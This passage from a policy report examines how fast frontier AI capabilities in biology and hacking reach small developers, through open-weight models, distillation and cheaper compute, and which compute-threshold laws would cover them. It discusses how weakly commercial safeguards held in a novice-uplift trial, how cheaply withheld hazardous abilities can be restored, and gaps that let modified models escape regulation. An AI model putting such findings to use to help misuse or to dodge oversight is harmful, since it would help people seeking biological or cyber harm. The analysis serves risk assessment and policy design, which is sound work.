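The compute for the largest of these models costs nearly as much as a small developer can spend, before salaries and failed experiments. But most of the relevant sequence data is public, so the developer wouldn't have to produce it. A specialized model is the most feasible option in this section for a small developer training from scratch.

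The revoked US order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The figure was provisional until the Commerce Department could define better criteria. ESM3 and Evo 2 would both have exceeded it, while the version of ESM-2 in the table would have fallen below it. None of the three comes near the general threshold. A model trained only on proteins or DNA doesn't have to cover history, programming or dozens of languages, so it can lead its field with a small fraction of a frontier model's compute.

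A lower threshold still measures size rather than danger. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links these models' scores to the ability to cause harm. In their experiments, leaving potentially hazardous data out of training made models worse at the excluded subjects and had little effect on others. Later training on that data cheaply restored most of the lost ability.

There is much less public evidence on chemistry. In 2022, a small American company reported that software it used to search for new drugs could also propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules. The company needed only its own server, so compute was no obstacle. But it did not make or test any of the molecules, and a proposed structure doesn't show whether someone could produce it.

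### From the screen to the laboratory

Models help novices a great deal as long as the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use models.

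The models often did better alone than with a novice, which means many participants either failed to get the best answers out of them or overruled good ones. The safeguards on commercial models made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little trouble getting the information they needed.

Laboratory work produced a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that modeled parts of a virology workflow. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

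Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet but no models. The best result for the models was on one core task, which 68.8% of their users completed, against 55.3% of the internet group. Even that difference could have been chance (P = 0.059). People with models got further on average, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

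So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 95% interval for the main result runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but its range was also wide and included no effect. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, interprets these results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as some confidence that there was no large effect, along with signs of a modest one.

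### Were clumsy hands or bad advice to blame?

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from doing experiments and find hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge does. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that participants wanted to watch the work being done.

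But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of what the participants did. According to participants' notebooks for one task, only 29 people with models had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 12 of the 29 with a workable plan (41%) succeeded. The original results had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, because they suggested that 56 people with models had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded.

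Choosing the materials and method required no manual skill, and a good model should have been able to help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, which is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models. This improvement doesn't remove the skill barrier, though, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

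*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people also exaggerate how hard the skills are to learn. It estimates that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision or weeks without it, weeks to months to learn to follow a whole protocol reliably, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. But it suggests that someone seeking to cause harm might not need that last level of expertise.

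The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet group completed one of the core tasks within eight weeks, without a teacher. But fewer than 10% completed all three, so learning individual skills in a few weeks doesn't mean someone can complete a long project. More time, or one experienced colleague, might have changed the result considerably.

### Models that do some of the practical work

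Models can now carry out some practical steps, not just explain them. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot and used it to complete a routine piece of molecular biology. o4-mini is smaller and older than today's best models, so this kind of help doesn't require a frontier model.

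At an AI-run laboratory in Shanghai, users describe an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and operate the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) says that such laboratories can reduce the practical expertise their users need. But people built the Shanghai laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. The published demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether novices could do dangerous work.

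AI still gives uneven help to a person doing lab work by hand. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight leading video models on making laboratory instruction videos. The videos often looked realistic but left out steps or put them in the wrong order, so a beginner couldn't rely on them alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental results. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but also remaining weaknesses. Interpreting a failed experiment is one of the hardest tasks for novices, so progress there could matter more than another high score on a written test.

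None of these studies tested whether someone could obtain the necessary laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. An attacker would have to find both without attracting attention, then check that the product worked. A model can suggest what to buy or which tests to run, but someone still has to get the materials and do the tests.

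These obstacles are greatest for a lone novice. A group with a few million dollars could rent a laboratory and hire trained staff instead of spending the money on chips. People with some university training in biology may also get more from a model than complete beginners, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The trials of novices are therefore weak evidence of what a small, well-funded group could do with the same open-weight model.

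## How soon does a frontier capability reach a small developer?

A small developer can usually download a model with a frontier capability three to six months after the capability first goes on sale. A developer training a model from scratch would probably have to wait two to four years for methods to improve enough, and longer without help from stronger models. Distillation can take only weeks, but it can't start until a model with the capability is publicly available. These estimates rest mostly on general benchmarks, and dangerous capabilities may spread more slowly.

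### Downloading a published model

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model available on a given date and finding when a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI did this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months.

That test was lenient because an open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

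The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, 2026. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Other major releases were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at launch. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a wider range on a similar index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

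Short trends are poor forecasts because single releases vary so much. In June 2026, Dborin extended a falling trend line in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and predicted that the gap would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the same date. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks, which was flat at just under five months, would have been a better guide.

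A newer trend could be misread in the same way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, which put open models about 4.4 months behind. But task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

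The true gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so a capability may have existed for months before the release from which the gap is measured. Some skills also take longer to spread. Lee and Barry find that open models are 6 to 7 months behind in hacking.

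The wait may be shorter than these studies suggest, because they test each model as released and a small developer can train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do through fine-tuning. With further training, a model that falls just short of a dangerous level on release might reach that level a few weeks later.

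### What if the publishers stopped?

All these lags depend on a company with a large computing budget choosing to publish its model's weights. Some companies that used to do this have since withheld the weights of particular models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an online service. Alibaba also offers some versions of Qwen only through an online service.

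If the Chinese companies had published nothing, the lag would have depended on the next-best publisher. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, so the lag would have been about six months instead of three. If everyone stopped publishing open-weight models, the lag would grow for as long as closed models improved.

Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. A company that gives away an expensive model needs another way to recover its cost. He also thinks closed laboratories could pull ahead in one technical area, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. A company whose customers run its model on their own computers gets much less of that feedback.

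Governments could also restrict the publication of open weights. Mozilla, which supports open models, reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and that a major American laboratory resumed publishing open weights. Neither event suggests that the supply is about to end.

### Having enough hardware to run it

A developer who has downloaded a model still needs chips to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag behind the frontier for models that fit on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The lag was 6.3 months on an index of general ability, 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond's science questions, and 12.4 months in users' head-to-head votes. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

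The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI assumed that a compressed model takes 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus about 9 gigabytes for the text it is working on and other overhead. Under these assumptions, the card's 32 gigabytes can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens, its working memory more than doubles, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, would need 17 such cards just to store its weights.

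Epoch AI's October 2026 list of its research on open models includes no newer measurement for consumer cards. The closest thing to an update is a forecast in Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the forecast points to the end of 2027 at the earliest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* rates GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. If Osman is right, the capability will take at least 21 months to get from a closed model to a gaming card, much longer than Epoch AI found in 2025. One speaker's forecast is weak evidence, but the lag may well have grown as the leading open models became too large for such cards.

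The limit matters most to someone who wants no company to see the work. Others can pay a company to run the model on its chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. If hacking followed the same trend, the Firefox attacks that cost Epoch AI's researchers about $1,000 each in October 2026 would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

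The same paper notes that much recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from more expensive models. A newly published capability may therefore be affordable for one attempt but not for thousands. The cost of running a model prevents large-scale misuse for longer than it prevents small-scale misuse.

### Training the capability from scratch

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a small developer can afford 10^24, or about $1.9 million at October's chip price. The developer has to wait until the compute needed has fallen 100-fold:

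wait in years = log(compute first needed / compute affordable) / log(yearly fall)

The table applies this to the range of yearly rates discussed earlier. The last column also assumes that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that AI hardware improved at about that rate between 2006 and 2021.

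| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait | Wait with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 8.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

The 1.7-fold rate comes from small models trained on web text alone, while the highest rates include distilled models. For a developer who can use published methods and synthetic data but has no strong teacher model, the rate is probably between 3-fold and 10-fold, which gives the estimate of two to four years.

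Cheaper chips shorten the wait most when methods improve slowly. They cut it by a year if methods improve 3-fold a year, but by only about a month at 60-fold. Prices can also rise for a while. The increase in H100 rents from $2 to $2.74 an hour adds about seven weeks to the wait at 10-fold and more than three months at 3-fold.

The wait doubles in every row for a developer who can afford only 10^22 FLOP, or about $19,000. It also grows if the new capability needs more compute to begin with. If it needs as much as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the wait in the 10-fold row rises from 2 years to 2.7.

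Real cases give some support to the middle of the table. Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with a tenth of the training compute. Its 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cost around $3 million at $2 per chip-hour, which the richest small developers could barely afford. But Google had experienced engineers and the results of many earlier experiments, and a small developer with the same chips might well have failed without them.

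Two older examples are near the slow end. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell almost fourfold each year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which is a drop of about threefold each year. Both comparisons are in dollars, so they include the effect of cheaper chips.

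### Why dangerous abilities may take longer, or no time at all

The yearly rates come mostly from tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Progress may be slower in laboratory work, where no program can quickly check the answers. Developers may also keep hazardous material out of their public datasets, so a small developer using them could match a frontier model on general tests and still lack the dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls 3-fold a year, rather than the average 10-fold, a developer with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would wait 4.2 years instead of 2.

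The calculation can also greatly overestimate the wait, because it assumes that the small developer has to reproduce the whole frontier model, when a specialized model might need far less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That much compute costs less than $200 today, so small developers may not have to wait at all for some capabilities.

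### When the best teacher is not for sale

The delay for distillation is the hardest to predict because it depends on what the leading companies sell. A developer who wants one narrow skill may need only a few days to fine-tune an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model goes on sale as soon as it is announced, the capability could spread within weeks. Hazardous capabilities would take longer to spread because commercial models usually refuse to supply the answers.

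If the company withholds the model, small developers have to wait until it changes its mind, a competitor sells something as good, or someone publishes an open-weight equivalent. Fasano and colleagues put the wait for an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview at about five months. Keeping the model private therefore delayed small developers by only months, in a field where other developers were close behind.

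Withholding models could delay small developers longer if all the leading companies did it at once. Companies that publish open-weight models also train on the outputs of closed ones, so they too would lose some of their best sources of training data. Small developers would then wait longer for capable models to download, though nobody knows how much longer.

Withholding a teacher model delays a small developer less if the developer wants to use it to train a broad new model. If distillation reduces the compute needed fourfold, the gap in the earlier example shrinks from 100-fold to 25-fold. If the gap then shrinks 3-fold a year, the wait drops from 4.2 years to 2.9. Keeping the teacher private for a year wouldn't change the 2.9-year wait, because the developer couldn't have done the training until much later anyway. The saving shouldn't be applied to the higher yearly rates, which already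 include distilled models, because that would count it twice.

### Why the largest developers get there first

Better methods and cheaper chips help everyone, and Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of what follows. A developer spends i dollars on compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this lets the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first.

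To add dates to the first section's example, suppose capability X takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, capability Y takes 10^28, and the compute needed for each falls tenfold a year.

| Year | Large laboratory, 10^26 FLOP | Small developer, 10^24 FLOP | Hobbyist, 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches X | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | Reaches Y | Reaches X | Neither |
| 4 | Beyond Y | Reaches Y | Reaches X |

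If budgets stay fixed, the small developer stays two years behind however fast the field advances. But the leaders spend more each year. If the large laboratory also quadruples its compute each year, it reaches Y after 1.25 years, while the small developer still needs four. The small developer's lag on Y therefore grows from 2 years to 2.75. Higher spending at the frontier doesn't delay the spread of X, but it lengthens the lag for later capabilities.

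The model also assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues note in the extended version of their paper (2023) that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers withhold new methods, the methods spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent rediscovery. If they reach small developers a year late, every wait in the calculation grows by a year.

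Frontier developers can lose their advantage on tasks where further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have produced almost no useful improvement since. Writing fraudulent emails may be close to this point, because a model that already writes as persuasively as a skilled person has little room to improve. On such tasks, small developers catch up completely, and defenders can't count on having a much better model.

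### What defenders can do with the time

Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the critical period. Its value depends on how people use it. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during the months when only they had Mythos Preview. That is a substantial head start, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows how an attacker can exploit that delay.

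Defenders also need to know that the critical period has begun. If a laboratory discovers a dangerous capability in a private model and tells nobody, outsiders don't benefit from the extra months. Pilz and colleagues therefore want leading developers to share such findings with governments. They also warn that publishing a model's weights ends the critical period immediately and irreversibly.

A better model may not help the defender in every field. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders may be more useful there, because they keep working after the weaker model has spread. Leading developers are more likely to be able to help defend against hacking, because they have better models and enough chips to run many more copies. However, a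 defensive system may need legal permission to act on sensitive networks.

A serious objection is that all of this only postpones the problem, because everyone eventually reaches any fixed level of ability. In the running example, someone with $1,900 could train the capability after five years if the cost fell 10-fold each year, or after ten and a half years if it fell 3-fold. Nobody knows whether the cost can fall that far, since every ability must need some minimum of compute, but it would be reckless to plan on it levelling off before then.

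The objection is weaker in software, where repairs raise the level of ability an attacker needs. For a new pathogen, that level may hardly rise unless governments use the time to build up screening, vaccines and surveillance. Pilz and colleagues accept that defenses may be inadequate against some capabilities, and that governments might then have to restrict the development of those capabilities. They also accept that a pause works best while few developers have the capability, which again makes the early months the most valuable.

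### What would change the forecast

Repeated tests of hacking and biology skills on private questions would be the most informative evidence about the lag for downloadable models. If the lag stayed below three months on such tests, a shorter estimate would be justified. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all offered their best models only as online services, the estimate should roughly double at first and then keep growing unless another publisher took their place. A new measurement of the lag for models that run on consumer graphics cards would show whether it really has grown since 2025.

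For training from scratch, the clearest test would be a result from a small group. Suppose Mythos Preview took 10^26 FLOP, although the true figure could be quite different. If someone with a budget of 10^24 FLOP matched its skill at building exploits before mid-2027, without using a stronger model's outputs or weights, then the compute needed for a given capability would be falling around 60-fold a year or faster. If nobody had managed it by mid-2030 despite serious attempts, the fall would be slower than 3-fold a year. Falling chip rental prices would shorten the wait slightly, while greater secrecy about data and methods would lengthen it.

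The estimate for distillation depends mainly on how long companies keep their strongest models private, and on whether competitors do the same. It should fall if a small developer shows that a few thousand answers can transfer a skill such as exploit building as well as they transfer mathematics. It should rise if a company withholds another model like Mythos Preview and no open-weight equivalent appears within a year.

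## Which small and distilled models do compute-threshold laws cover?

Compute-threshold laws cover hardly any of the models small developers could make. None of the main laws passed by December 2026 places duties on someone who further trains a mid-sized open-weight model on a stronger model's outputs, even if the result has a dangerous capability. EU law treats such a small change as a modification of someone else's model. The California and New York laws start at 10^26 FLOP, and the resulting model stays far below that even when the base model's pretraining is counted.

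The student model from the distillation example is a good test case. Its base is a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. A small developer downloads the base model and trains it once on a stronger model's solutions. This training takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP and costs about $1,500 at October's chip price.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What decides the case | Duties |
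|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Further training is 0.02% of the base model's compute, and the limit is one third | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the law starts at 10^26 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same test as California | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill before the US House | Same 10^26 test | None |

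"None" here means no duties under these particular rules. Someone who uses the model to break into a network still commits a crime.

### The European Union: whose model is it?

The AI Act has two compute thresholds. Under guidelines from the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, meaning whoever places the model on the market, must document it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

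Alibaba's base model falls between the two thresholds, so it counts as general-purpose but is not presumed to pose systemic risk. Its publisher may also be exempt from some of the ordinary duties. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*, models under free and open-source licences can qualify for exemptions unless they pose systemic risk or the publisher charges for commercial use.

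Under the guidelines, the small developer in the example is a downstream modifier. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original model took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times what the developer used. Reaching it would cost about $2.2 million at October's price, which only the richest small developers could afford.

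A developer who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it gets a fixed limit instead. Freshfields gives this limit as a third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. For the Qwen model, the fixed limit would be 35 times lower than the limit based on its actual compute, and a developer could cross it for about $63,000. The example still uses 42 times less compute than the fixed limit. In practice, this developer can estimate the original compute from the published numbers of parameters and tokens, and has a good reason to, since the estimate would give a higher limit.

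It is less clear whether a smaller modification can ever make someone a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider through modification as exceptional, happening "specifically when" the modification passes one third. But Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, says the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment, with the one-third test as a general presumption. The difference matters for distillation, because a little compute can change a model a lot. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score on competition mathematics with about 7 chip-hours of training. A regulator who looked at capabilities might consider that a significant change, even though it took almost no compute. The FAQ makes it more likely that only modifications above one third count, so the table entry is "None".

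Even above one third, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. The summary also says that the one-third test never applies to the original provider. If Alibaba itself trained the model on a stronger model's outputs, that training would be part of the same model's lifecycle, and Alibaba would remain responsible for the whole model. The legal consequences of the same 8 × 10^20 FLOP of training therefore depend on who does the training.

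This leaves a gap when several developers work in turn. Suppose one developer adds training worth 30% of the original compute and publishes the result, and two more developers then do the same in turn. If regulators compare each step with the original model, no developer exceeds the one-third threshold, although together they have added 90%. None of them would be a provider unless the Commission also considered how much the model's capabilities had changed.

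### Designating a model below the threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. This is the only one of the four measures in the table that can apply stricter rules to a low-compute model because its data is good.

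The power may not cover a dangerous small model, because the model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of "the most advanced models". According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines left this standard broad because it is expected to change. A model two years behind the frontier might give a novice real help with a weapon and still not meet it. The criteria also make it easier to designate widely used models. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a lone developer's hacking model would have none.

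If further training doesn't create a new model, the developer who did it isn't a provider, so Alibaba may be the only company that can be given the extra duties. To give them to anyone else, the Commission would presumably have to find that the modification was a significant change. Most duties also begin only when someone places a model on the market, so they don't apply to a person who trains one privately and never offers it to anyone.

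Small developers who train from scratch are more likely to have duties in the EU. Training a model at the 10^23 FLOP threshold costs about $190,000, so a developer with $3 million could train a general-purpose model with about sixteen times that much compute. If it released the model in the EU, it would have the ordinary documentation duties. The documentation could help an outsider find out how the developer built the model, but the duties don't require anyone to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

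### California and New York: 10^26 or nothing

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one that was trained on a broad dataset using more than 10^26 operations, is designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

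In the example, the sum is 3.5 × 10^24 plus 8 × 10^20, which still rounds to 3.5 × 10^24, or about 1/29 of the threshold. The developer could repeat the further training 100,000 times and stay below the threshold.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must write, follow and publish a safety framework. Smaller companies that train a frontier model have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release it. The revenue test doesn't affect the example, because a model below 10^26 FLOP isn't a frontier model under the law.

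A model's capabilities don't affect whether the law covers it either. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons among the catastrophic risks the law addresses, but the law's definition includes only risks from frontier models. A 32-billion-parameter model that gave such help would not become a frontier model by doing so, and no California official can designate models as the Commission can.

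New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models. Lawmakers passed the act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that they would amend it. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from those by "knowledge distillation" if the compute for that step cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

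Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment to the RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amended law, the example has the same result in New York as in California.

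The result would have been the same under the original clause, for three reasons. First, the further training cost $1,500, and the clause's threshold was $5 million, more than 3,000 times as much. Second, the teacher had to be a frontier model, and DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, was not one. Third, the duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause was aimed at rich companies that might sell a distilled model in place of the large one, and removing it made no difference to small developers.

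Its definition of distillation was also narrow. Skadden describes it as supervised learning in which a larger model or its output trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A distilled model with one excellent skill but poor general knowledge might not have qualified, and a model larger than the one that trained it would not have.

### What if the base model is above the threshold?

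The American definitions get harder to apply when a small developer starts with a larger model. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer adds the same $1,500 of training. Counting the original run and the fine-tuning together puts the new model above 10^26 FLOP, but the original run alone already exceeds that threshold.

The developer of such a model may still not be a "frontier developer". SB 53 reserves that term for a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The small developer used 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and somebody else used the rest. The more natural reading seems to be that only the developer's own compute counts, which leaves no one responsible for the modified model. If the base model's compute also counts toward the total of whoever modifies it, a hobbyist who fine-tunes the model has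 to publish a transparency report.

The EU rule avoids this by making a developer who modifies a model a provider only if the new training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $76 million, so a small developer has no duties as a provider. The original model's publisher has those duties, and no open-source exemption applies because the model is above 10^25 FLOP. The EU rule is clearer, but the developer who adds the dangerous skill still doesn't have to assess it.

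### The bills before Congress

No federal law in the United States sets a compute threshold for AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order did, until his successor revoked it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the order had two complementary definitions of the models it covered. One was based on a model's features, including at least tens of billions of parameters and either strong performance at dangerous tasks or the potential to reach it after easy modification. The other was a provisional compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A 32-billion-parameter model might have met the first definition while falling far short of the second, but the compute threshold determined whether its developer had to report.

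The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. This definition is almost word for word the same as California's and leaves the same uncertainty about who is responsible for a modified model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

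The July bill has three levels of developer. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties at each level, and a company at a higher level also has all the duties of the levels below it.

| Level | Test, over the past three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
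| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly audit |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The distilled student doesn't reach the first level, but the bill could still affect its developer indirectly, through the companies that publish base models. The bill gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company with a model above 10^26 would therefore have to consider the risks of publishing it. After publication, no one has much control over how the model is fine-tuned. Alibaba's 3.5 × 10^24 model would not need the assessment.

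The July text also let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It told the regulator to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account when setting the level. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP next year could match one trained with just over 10^26 this year. The regulator could find this in the review it conducts every two years, but it could not lower the threshold to cover the newer model.

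Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The article describes these requirements but gives no compute threshold for any of the three bills.

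That test matters a great deal for small developers. If the MONITOR Act's licence applied only above 10^26 FLOP, the student would need no approval. If it applied to any model with certain hacking or biology skills, the developer would need approval after $1,500 of training, and someone would have to pay to test for those skills. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the SAFE AI Act would set federal requirements for "frontier" AI and adapt as the technology changes. The announcement doesn't define "frontier" by compute, and the definition could become broader or narrower as the law adapts.

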